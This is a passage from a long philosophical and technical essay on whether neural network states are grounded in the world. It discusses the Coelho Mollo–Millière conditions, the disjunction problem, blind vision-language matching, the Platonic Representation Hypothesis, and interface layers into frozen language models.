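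Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue more cautiously that text prediction may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They report that classifiers trained on its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In later experiments, researchers changed the activations to represent one player's piece as the other's, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

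The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the board state, but it is less clear whether the intervention shows a connection to something beyond text. In Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so an internal state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the list. By contrast, no list of words determines whether a dog is in the yard. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect such grounding only in limited domains.

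Because history matters on this account, the states of two identical networks can differ in meaning. Suppose an untrained model's random initial weights happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two would behave alike, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would not be about anything, at least until it had some training of its own. The example adapts Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created by lightning.

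They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that even a brief history of learning can begin to give states a function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also favours Shea's theory for machine learning, because it drops many of the evolutionary requirements of earlier theories.

If a network's training history partly determines what its internal states represent, no test on its weights, activations or outputs can establish that a state is grounded. A researcher would also need to know what the training rewarded.

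### Why seeing or having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, then neither sight nor a body is necessary for grounded meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they aren't sufficient either, using examples of systems that have them but lack the right training.

CLIP's vectors carry information about what its input photographs show, but its training rewards only the correct pairing of pictures and captions. Some researchers see no obvious pressure on CLIP's states to track features of the world beyond what this task needs, so they doubt that CLIP is referentially grounded.

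This verdict is hard to reconcile with their argument about text prediction. They think training on Othello transcripts can select for states that track the board, even though it rewards only correct predictions, because tracking the board is an efficient way to predict. States that track dogs may likewise be an efficient way to match pictures with captions that mention dogs. Captioned photographs are much messier than a board game, but so is ordinary text. The case for CLIP therefore seems no weaker than the case for a language model without preference tuning.

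Their example for embodiment is SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot. Its developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. By contrast, RT-2's developers took a model of images and text and trained it to produce robot actions that achieve goals, which plausibly selected for states that carry information about the objects the robot handles.

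In a 2026 post on the philosophy site the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements. They consider these systems the most interesting cases, since some internal states persist in them because they help the system choose actions that succeed.

### Objections to the two conditions

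Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the Brains Blog post, rejected the whole approach. He wrote that no causal relation can amount to meaning, just as a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper already separates representing from understanding, since neurons that detect edges understand nothing about them. Stegemann's deeper claim, that aboutness itself can't be explained causally, would defeat their account if true, but he gives little argument for it.

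A second commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, made a more awkward comparison with PID controllers, the feedback devices that hold an oven or a motor at a chosen setting. People tune them to guide successful behaviour, so he asked how a language model differs. One possible answer is that it needn't differ in kind, and that a controller's signal represents temperature in a very thin sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that many simple biological systems have states with meaning of their own. But if a controller qualifies too, we learn very little about how capable a system is from calling its states grounded.

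Other objections concern the information condition. In *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post replying to the preprint, Harnad (2023) accepted that people learn most words through other words. By his account, about a thousand directly grounded words are enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But those thousand must be connected to what they name through perception and action, and a text-only model has no such connection. This weakens the uranium example, because the person who reads about uranium already knows rocks, metal and heat firsthand.

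Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related distinction between causal ancestry and causal coupling. A frog's fly detector is coupled to the fly because it stops firing when the fly leaves the frog's field of view. A language model's state for "fire" has only causal ancestry, since real fires are in its past but no fire controls it now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently because going outside is now deadly, but the model keeps recommending a walk in the fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

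In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they maintain that it affects how states come to have meaning, not whether they have it. The Mars example supports them to some extent. Bad advice about fresh air seems to express a false belief about the outdoors, and a belief must be about the outdoors to be false of it. But the example also shows that the model can't correct itself by looking.

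Cojocariu also argues that resembling something is different from referring to it. A photograph of a cat preserves the layout of the scene without referring to the cat, although light from a real cat produced it. He likens a language model to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which has the same structure but no contact with any cat. This argument counts against the view that resemblance is enough for meaning. It is weaker against Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they require the system to use the information, and neither picture does.

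The selection condition has attracted the most criticism. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that preference tuning, a relatively marginal part of training, should determine whether a model's outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he conflates two questions, since preference tuning may add little to the quality of a model's answers and still introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

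A more serious difficulty is that the judges may not provide the right standard. Cojocariu points out that people rate text according to their own beliefs, so the model's connection to the world derives from theirs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, similarly concludes that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs.

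If all the judges share a false belief about medicine, training will strengthen states that agree with the belief and weaken states that track the medical facts. Where the belief and the facts lead to the same answer, the history of rewards doesn't show whether the states were selected for matching the belief or the facts. The objection is weaker when a test replaces the judges, as when developers reward a model for writing programs that run correctly.

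Cojocariu's own standard is much stricter. He thinks grounding begins with an organism's encounters with things that matter to it, as when a child gets to know cats before learning the word. On his view, adding a camera to a network that learns from large batches of data would not help. This may be a reasonable standard for human meaning, but it can't help us label a network's states. It rules out every state in a conventionally trained encoder, so it gives no reason to call a stripe detector "stripes" rather than "fish".

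### Flies, specks and the disjunction problem

Even if both conditions hold, a state may have carried information about several things. A frog's detector fires for a passing fly and also for a small dark pellet. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Adding its cause to the list could turn any error into a correct detection. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

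Fred Dretske answered by looking only at the period in which the system learns. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of that period, so later misfires can count as errors. Jerry Fodor objected that a pellet would also have triggered the state during learning if one had appeared. He proposed that a state means the cause on which its other causes depend. A horse on a dark night might make someone think "cow", but only because cows prompt that thought. Cows would still prompt it if horses never did.

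Ruth Millikan looked instead at how the rest of the system uses the state. Striking helped the frog's ancestors only when the target was food, so on her account the state means something like "food", and snapping at a pellet is an error. Critics reply that if nearly all small dark moving things in the frog's past were edible flies, its history fits several descriptions equally well. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports similar doubts about whether behaviour and evolutionary history can settle exactly what a state represents. Writers who apply these theories to AI also disagree about the standard example. Cojocariu says the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies, while Goldstein and Levinstein say the toad's represents small, dark, moving objects.

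The same choice arises for a learned visual feature. Suppose developers train an image classifier on wildlife photographs in which every zebra has visible stripes and nothing else does. One direction in the network becomes active for zebras, and after training it also becomes active for a pedestrian crossing. The three theories then give different results:

- On Dretske's theory the result is a tie, because during training the state carried information about zebras and about stripes equally well. At least the learning period has a clear end here, since the developers stopped training at a definite step.
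- On Fodor's theory the state most likely means "stripes". Zebras activate it only through their stripes, so a zebra dyed grey would not. The crossing is no mistake.
- On Millikan's theory it most likely means "zebra". Later layers used the state to choose the answer "zebra", and that use succeeded only when a zebra was in the picture. The crossing is a mistake.

A fourth possibility is that the state means "what the labellers call a zebra". Training compared the classifier's answers with labels that people had written, never with the animals. If those people had consistently labelled okapis as zebras, training would have rewarded the network for doing the same. This possibility is the objection about human beliefs in another form.

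Experiments can settle part of this. Testing the model on pictures of dyed zebras and pedestrian crossings would show what activates the direction, and interventions would show what later layers do with it. But someone could have all of these results and still not know whether to call the response to the crossing an error.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations, so they consider traditional worries about exact content misguided. On their approach, a researcher may choose the description that best explains the system's successes and failures. The classifier requires two descriptions: the direction responds to stripes, and training shaped it to help identify zebras. The difference between them explains the error at the crossing, and a one-word label would leave out that difference.

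### One system, three histories

A system that describes pictures may have three separately trained parts: an encoder, a language model, and an interface layer. Suppose the encoder learned from photographs alone, by giving similar vectors to two overlapping crops of the same photograph. Developers then trained the interface layer on captions while keeping the encoder and language model frozen. The two conditions give a different result for each part.

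The encoder easily meets the information condition. If the animal walks out of the camera's view, the encoder's state changes, which is the kind of coupling that Cojocariu finds missing in language models. It is less obvious what the encoder's training selected for. Two crops of a zebra's flank share stripes, colours and lighting, so training rewarded states that carry information about these. It may also have rewarded states that track the kind of animal, but only if that helped to match the crops. An encoder of the same design that learned from species labels, or from a robot's successes, could have states with different contents.

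The interface layer gets all its information about the scene from the encoder. Training changed the layer only to make the frozen language model more likely to produce the human caption. Its most obvious function is therefore to prompt the right words. Any vector that prompts them will work, whether it carries information about zebras or only about striped animals on dry grass.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such a layer provides a form of sensorimotor grounding but adds nothing to the language model's referential grounding. By their own reasoning, though, the layer might have referential grounding itself. If judges who prefer true answers can give a language model's states a function that depends on the world, people who write true captions might give the layer's states such a function too. The objection about borrowed human beliefs would then also apply to the layer.

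The frozen language model finished its training before it received any pictures. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, its states for "zebra" may already be about zebras through text training and preference tuning. Connecting the layer lets photographs activate these states, but it gives them no new history of selection, because none of the model's weights changed in response to a picture.

Now suppose the system receives a photograph of a pedestrian crossing and writes "a zebra on a road".

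| Part | What its training rewarded | What its state is plausibly about | Is the state right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Similar vectors for crops of one photograph | Stripes | Yes |
| Interface layer | Vectors that lead to the human caption | What a person would write about the picture | No |
| Frozen language model | Predicting text, and perhaps preferred answers | Zebras | No |

The contents in the table are the most plausible readings, though the disjunction problem affects each of them. Despite this uncertainty, the encoder's state can be correct about the stripes while the language model's state is wrong about a zebra. A researcher who reads the sentence and labels the encoder's state "zebra" has attributed the language model's content to the encoder, and may then try to repair an encoder that made no error.

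Information can also disappear between the parts. The encoder might separate two species of zebra by the width of their stripes. If the captions call both "zebra", training doesn't push the layer to preserve the difference, and the description will leave it out.

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a more modular theory of meaning, in which components get their content from different histories and roles. They also think a network's contents may be partly or wholly alien, because the network might track features that help with prediction or control but match no human category.

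## Whether matching geometry fixes what words refer to

A language model trained on text and an encoder trained on photographs both place similar things near each other, even before anyone connects the two models. The word "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to "airplane", and photographs of cats lie closer to photographs of dogs than to photographs of airplanes. If the two patterns agreed in enough detail, one could align them and match each word to its kind of picture without any labelled examples.

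The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that a system could probably learn what words refer to by matching geometry. People write about the world, so the words that occur together in text reflect which things occur together in the world, as do photographs. He imagines a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language model and a one-pixel camera. In the broadcasts, "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, "yellow" and "turquoise" in slightly different ones. After years of this, the model's colour words form almost the same arrangement as the colours that reach the camera, and matching the two links each word to its colour.

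If Søgaard is right, the link between a system's text and its photographs is already in the data, even if training never linked the two. Bender and Koller would then be wrong to call it ridiculous to quiz such a system about jumping dogs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a similar reply to their octopus thought experiment, arguing that the relations between words in text are rich enough to approximate sensory grounding.

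### Pairing two spaces without a dictionary

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, turned the idea into a procedure. For each concept, they average the vectors of many images to get one point, and average the vectors of several phrases to get another. They then compute the distance between every two image points and between every two word points. They never compute a distance between an image and a word, which would mean nothing because the two spaces have different axes. Instead, they look for the pairing π that makes the two tables of distances agree best. In a simple version, that is the pairing with the smallest value of

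Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

where Xᵢⱼ is the distance between image points i and j, and the Y term is the distance between the words that π assigns to them.

A case with four animals can be done by hand. Four groups of images and four words allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings. Suppose the image groups lie at these distances, and the words at exactly the same ones:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Tiger and lion | 8 |
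| Zebra and cow | 9 |
| Tiger and zebra | 10 |
| Lion and cow | 11 |
| Lion and zebra | 12 |
| Tiger and cow | 13 |

The correct pairing has a total squared error of zero, counting each pair of animals once. Swapping the words "tiger" and "lion" makes four distances wrong by two units each, for a total squared error of 16. Because all six distances differ, every wrong pairing has an error above zero, so the distances alone are enough to identify the correct one.

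The correct pairing fits better by only a small margin. Swapping "tiger" with "lion" and "zebra" with "cow" makes four distances wrong by one unit each, for a total error of 4. If the text model had placed tiger and zebra at 11, lion and cow at 10, lion and zebra at 13, and tiger and cow at 12, this wrong pairing would fit perfectly and the correct one would not.

If the animals are instead at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's imagined classifier, all four sides are equal and so are both diagonals. Turning the square gives four pairings of animals with words, and flipping it over and turning it gives four more. All eight preserve every distance, but only one is correct. Someone who picks among the eight at random will get one animal right on average, which is no better than picking among all 24 possible pairings. The matching does establish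 which animals are opposite each other, but no better algorithm could choose among the eight, because they fit equally well.

### What symmetry leaves open

Colours are the classic example. If red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple are equally spaced around a circle, 12 of the 720 ways to pair these hues with six words preserve all the distances. One of the 12 exchanges red with green, orange with yellow, and blue with purple.

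John Locke raised the human version of this puzzle in the seventeenth century. A violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. If the whole spectrum were inverted in this way, both people would judge the same colours to be similar and call them by the same names, so comparing their judgements would not reveal the difference. Similarly, if an encoder's colour states formed a perfect circle, a researcher could not tell from the geometry alone which state matched "red" and which matched "green".

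Real colours are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so an inversion that swapped them would also disturb judgements of lightness. Søgaard allows for the problem of symmetry, since his argument holds only if the colour words are not equally spaced on a sphere. Researchers would need to measure whether a given set of concepts is asymmetrical enough to rule out such an inversion. Schnaus and colleagues list symmetry among the limits of their method.

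Two older arguments challenge the idea that matching geometry fixes what words refer to, even where there is no symmetry. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined reshuffling the objects that words refer to, so that "cat" referred to cherries. If we reinterpret every other word to match, including words for relations such as "on", every true sentence stays true. So the truth of all our sentences together can't establish that "cat" refers to cats.

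Putnam's trick works only because it also reinterprets the relations. Blind matching rules this out because distance is calculated in a fixed way in each space, so a wrong pairing can fit badly. But this constraint depends on a researcher's decision, found in neither space, that distances between images should correspond to distances between words.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, because one can define a relation by listing which members stand in it. To claim something substantial, Russell had to say which relation he meant, which requires knowing more than structure.

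For the four animals, a seating plan with the same six distances between its chairs would match the words as well as the image vectors do, but nobody would conclude that the chairs represent tigers and lions. The case for the image vectors is stronger because photographs of tigers and lions produced them, a causal fact that the distances do not include.

### Colour and direction in models trained on text

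In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested how much of this structure models learn from text. They compared the vectors of 18 common colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They ranked all pairs of colours by similarity in both spaces and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. The best layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 0.26. This agreement was weak but real, since it disappeared when they shuffled the colours. It came mostly from broad clusters, such as violet lying near purple and far from olive, and the order within clusters did not consistently match.

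They also fitted a linear map from word vectors to colour positions, using known pairs. BERT's vectors explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than they did when the colours were shuffled. A table of how often each colour word appears next to other words gave a gain of 72 points. So most of the colour structure that the map recovers is available from simple counts, without a sophisticated model of the world.

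Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text model that has been shown a few directions or colours can work out the others. They wrote each direction or colour as text, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 whose position illustrates "north", or three numbers for a colour's red, green and blue. They might give GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, examples of north and east in the prompt and then test it on south and west.

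GPT-3 could have memorised some of this, because its training text includes grids with the word "left" nearby and tables of colour codes. So Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. They compare it to being lost in the woods with a companion who points east and calls it north. You will take west for south, because you reason from the relations between directions. If the model does the same, it should cope equally well with a rotated world, but not with a random one in which they assigned the names arbitrarily. These are the shares of unseen concepts for which GPT-3's first answer was correct:

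| Concepts | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scores are low, and the marking was lenient ("red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red"). The four smaller models stayed near or below chance for directions and spatial terms. Still, rotating the worlds barely lowered GPT-3's scores, which is good evidence that it used relations rather than memorised positions.

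The same result counts against the idea that relations alone fix what words refer to. GPT-3 could treat the top of the grid as north in one prompt and the right-hand side as north in another. Both fit what it knew about how directions relate to each other, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied.

Blind matching is a more demanding test of colour. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used ratings of how similar pairs drawn from 93 colours looked to 426 people with typical colour vision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs. The researchers then removed the labels and searched for the pairing of human and model colours that best preserved the similarity ratings. A random pairing would match about 1% of the colours correctly.

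| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

In the first two rows, the LAB formula correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet it can't identify individual colours. Correlations of around 0.7, common in studies of this kind, are therefore weak evidence that one could find the right word for a particular state.

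GPT-4's score is less relevant to Søgaard's radio than it seems. The prompts gave each colour as a HEX code, which encodes its amounts of red, green and blue, so the model never had to connect a colour word to anything. The score is also based on GPT-4's written ratings rather than its internal states. Kawakita and colleagues included GPT-4 partly to explore the effect of visual input, so it isn't a clear example of a text-only model.

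Colour-blind people's ratings of how similar colours are don't match those of people with typical colour vision. Yet both groups live in the same world and speak the same language, and when colour-blind people mention a red car, they mean the red car. So two speakers can evidently use a word to refer to the same thing even when their similarity ratings have different geometries.

Colour may also be an unusually easy case, because people talk about it so much. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared models with human ratings of words on many dimensions. Text alone was enough for domains such as emotion, but the models represented sensory and motor features poorly. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that the difference extends to abstract concepts. When 21 language models listed the properties of these concepts, their grounding differed from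 people's consistently and by a large margin.

### Matching photographs with words

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), including Søgaard, took the average vector of each kind of object in a large photograph collection and the average vector of its name in Wikipedia sentences. Using 70% of the concepts as labelled pairs, they found the rotation that best mapped the image vectors onto the word vectors. They then applied it to the remaining concepts and searched 79,059 candidate words for the nearest match to each.

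In the best cases, the correct word was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of concepts, and among the nearest ten for up to 20%. The control with shuffled words stayed below 1%, so the two spaces clearly share structure. But 100 words is a large neighbourhood. Li and colleagues describe it as roughly a coarse semantic class. For photographs of the royal palm, it included "coconut palm", "palm tree", "palazzo", "palatinate" and "regency". Some of these seem to be there because of their spelling or the word "royal", neither of which is visible in a photograph of a tree.

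Li and colleagues reason that vision models and language models have only the world in common, so any similarity between them must come from the world. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The vision models that matched language best were ResNets, which learned from photographs that people had sorted into named classes. Those that matched worst learned to fill in missing parts of images, without labels. Human categories may therefore have influenced both kinds of model.

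Li and colleagues still needed thousands of labelled pairs, whereas Schnaus and colleagues needed none for the matching step. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them to words, few enough to find the best one with certainty. Most of their vision models matched more than the 10% of classes expected by chance. DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, reached 80% on one set of photographs and 100% on another, with a language model chosen to suit each set.

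A nearly optimal pairing still misnamed many classes, as the animals at distances 8 to 13 would suggest. In one comparison, the methods that always found the best pairing named every class correctly, while a standard method that found only a fairly good one named 38% correctly.

The procedure also used more prior information than "blind" suggests. The photographs were sorted into classes by label before averaging, and the ten words were known to include the correct name for each class. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues picked the subsets of classes whose distances agreed best between the two spaces, which requires knowing the correct pairing in advance. On those favourable subsets, accuracy was often high with fewer than 40 classes and declined with more.

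The experiment in which an algorithm grouped the photographs without labels is a better test of Søgaard's claim. The best combination classified 51.1% of images correctly and the worst 26.8%, where chance would give 10%. The best result is impressive for a system with no labelled pictures, but it is still far from a usable set of labels.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that such spaces should agree because networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality, much as the prisoners in Plato's cave might infer the real world from shadows on the wall.

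Their mathematical argument starts from a simplified world made of separate events. A camera and a writer each record every event, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A network then learns which records tend to occur close together. For a common family of training methods, the similarity it ends up assigning to two records a and b is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + a constant

which measures how much more often a occurs near b than it occurs in general. Since pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, these numbers are the same for both, and so is the geometry. Huh and colleagues infer that a language model would have some grounding in the visual domain even if it never received a picture.

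The formula bases similarity on what occurs together. This is a problem for anyone choosing labels, because a perfect match between two spaces can reflect a surface correlation. In the 1,000 fruit scenes described earlier, ripeness was 1.8 times as common among red fruit as among fruit in general, so the formula would place "red" and "ripe" closer together whether it was applied to pictures or to text.

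Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The score is the average fraction of neighbours shared, so 1 means the lists always match, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

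Later studies have mostly narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some popular measures of similarity rise merely because larger models have vectors with more dimensions, and because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times, recording how high the score went by chance, and counting only the excess. The correlation between alignment and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are, which is a problem for a matching method that works from distances.

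Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collection, so the measure still worked at that size.

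Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, at 1% of its size, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so what Gröger and colleagues call local structure is agreement about broad categories. I think this reading is right, though a score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give. The gains from longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

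Other re-tests raise doubts about where the remaining agreement comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found more similarity between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), so shared architecture alone can produce a high score. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that representations converge towards language across 58 models and three kinds of data. If that holds up, the common structure may come as much from how people describe the world as from the world itself.

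### What an anchor adds

In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Sven Eichholtz argues that Søgaard's system would not have learned reference even if the geometry matched perfectly. One of his objections is that the alignment methods bring in meaning from outside, which he calls semantic contamination. Labelled pairs, such as those used by Li and colleagues, are an obvious way for this to happen. Blind matching avoids part of this objection, but people still chose the classes and the list of words.

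He also argues that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The colour-blind raters and the seating plan seem to me to support both claims. His remaining objection is that the matched vectors lack the right history, which Coelho Mollo and Millière would also require. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a similar problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which has no criterion for what a state represents, so researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

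These objections defeat the claim that matching geometry *makes* a word refer to something. They matter less to a researcher who needs only evidence for how to label an encoder's state. If the state is already about zebras, because of what caused it and what training selected it for, then its position among the other states is evidence that "zebra" is the right word for it.

That evidence becomes much stronger with a few known pairs. In the square of animals, one correct pair cuts the eight possible pairings to two. A second pair leaves only one if the two animals are neighbours, but not if they are diagonally opposite, because flipping the square along that diagonal leaves both in place. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the same kind of help by stating in their prompts which side of the grid was north.

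*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A rotation between two models' vectors, fitted on some words as anchors, also works approximately for words left out. The experimenters took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model. This changed the object the model reported in that region, but not its reports elsewhere. The result is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the matched vector had the effect one would expect from the word. Like any intervention, though, it doesn't show what normally activates the model's internal state.

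Known pairs used as anchors can also preserve the confusion they are meant to remove. If every pair joins the word "ripe" to a picture of ripe red fruit, the anchors fit a state for redness just as well as one for ripeness. The geometry won't separate the two either, because "red" and "ripe" are close neighbours in both spaces, and Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language stop matching at that scale. A pair that breaks the correlation, such as a picture of a green fig labelled "ripe", would separate them.

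## What an interface layer carries into a frozen language model

A few labelled pairs can be enough to match pictures with words when the geometry of their representations doesn't determine the match. An interface layer learns from millions of such pairs, in this case captioned photographs, and the frozen language model can then describe new photographs fairly well. But the layer is trained only to make the model produce the right words. The accuracy of the descriptions is easy enough to measure, but it is harder to tell whether the layer conveys grounded meaning or only surface correlations.

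### The training objective

For an image x, the encoder E outputs a set of vectors V, often one for each small patch of the picture. The interface layer P turns them into Z, the vectors that the language model receives in place of opening words:

V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

If p is the probability that the language model gives to a word, the loss for a caption made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | Z, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

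Training changes only the weights of P to lower this loss, which makes the true caption more likely. The loss has no term that compares Z with V or with any word's embedding.

The approach goes back to a system called Frozen. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) placed an image encoder, which turned each picture into just two vectors, in front of a frozen language model with seven billion parameters. They trained the whole encoder, not only a layer behind it, on about three million captioned pictures. Frozen therefore shows that captions can shape visual states to suit a language model, but not that states learned separately would suit it.

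In one hand-picked example, the system was shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. The training captions had general words such as "person" in place of names, so the name must have come from the text the language model was trained on. Z only had to carry "aeroplane", or something close to it.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a blind version of Frozen on blacked-out pictures. With four worked examples in the prompt, Frozen answered 38.2% of the balanced VQA questions correctly and the blind version answered 33.3%, so the pictures added about five points.

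### One matrix and three kinds of encoder

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* tested whether a frozen language model can also use image representations learned separately from it. Merullo and colleagues froze both the image encoder and GPT-J and trained only a linear map between them, a method they call LiMBeR. They trained the map on the same caption dataset as Frozen, for about ten passes.

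The three encoders were trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, without any words. NF-ResNet learned to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, which people had chosen and named. CLIP learned from full captions. An NF-ResNet with random weights served as a baseline for how much the map could achieve by itself.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Animals named correctly | Closeness of wrong names | Questions answered correctly |
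|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% | 0.64 | 37.4% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% | 0.80 | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | Class labels | 28.5 | 43% | 0.81 | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Full captions | 43.9 | 59% | 0.79 | 40.3% |
| No image | – | – | – | – | 37.0% |

The caption score is CIDEr-D, which is higher when a caption shares words with the captions people wrote for the same picture, with more weight on informative words. The pictures came from NoCaps, which was built to include objects rare in other caption collections. The last column gives accuracy on VQA with four worked examples in the prompt.

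BEIT's caption score is nearly four times that of the untrained network, so a text model can use something from an encoder trained without language. But language in the encoder's training helped a great deal. The three encoders differ in design and in how many vectors they supply (196 for BEIT, 144 for CLIP and two for NF-ResNet), so the comparison between them is rather loose. A cleaner comparison used BEIT after further training on class labels. Its score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. The design had not changed, so the labels probably account for most of the gain.

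The animal test used 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a caption counted as correct if it contained the animal's name. The percentages are somewhat too low. Six animals with two-word names, including the polar bear and the Siamese cat, scored zero with every encoder, probably because the scoring program looked up one word at a time. BEIT's average also combines very different results for different animals. With BEIT, the captions correctly named 85% of horses, 77% of zebras and 75% of tigers, but practically no raccoons or pandas.

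When a caption named the wrong animal, Merullo and colleagues measured how close that name was to the right one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind. All three trained encoders scored about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. An animal picked at random from the list of fifty would score 0.76, because the animals are all fairly closely related. The 0.04 advantage is weak support for the paper's conclusion that BEIT passes on coarse visual concepts even when it misses the exact category.

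A second measure compares the known properties of the animals named in the captions, such as claws or stripes, with those of the real animal. BEIT averaged 0.89 and random picks 0.71, but BEIT's average includes captions that named the animal correctly. Among animals that BEIT almost never named correctly, captions for hamsters scored 0.83 against 0.70 for random picks, while those for bats and chimpanzees scored no better than random. So the interface layer does seem to carry coarse concepts for some animals, but the evidence varies more between animals than the averages suggest.

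### When one recognised word brings others with it

Merullo and colleagues warn of "LM runoff", in which a language model that recognises a beach may go on to mention someone building a sandcastle, whether or not that detail came from the picture. The grass in the caption about a dog is a similar case. Merullo and colleagues expect the effect to be limited and point to their blind model as a further safeguard.

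The blind model doesn't quite provide that safeguard, because without an image it never gets the word "beach". A system that recognises only the beach could guess the sandcastle from it and so beat the blind model on that detail too. A closer control would give the language model the word "beach" as text, without the image, and count how many other details it gets right. Naming a single animal leaves less room for such guesses, though a system that recognises a savanna could still guess "zebra".

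### Why a picture can lower the score

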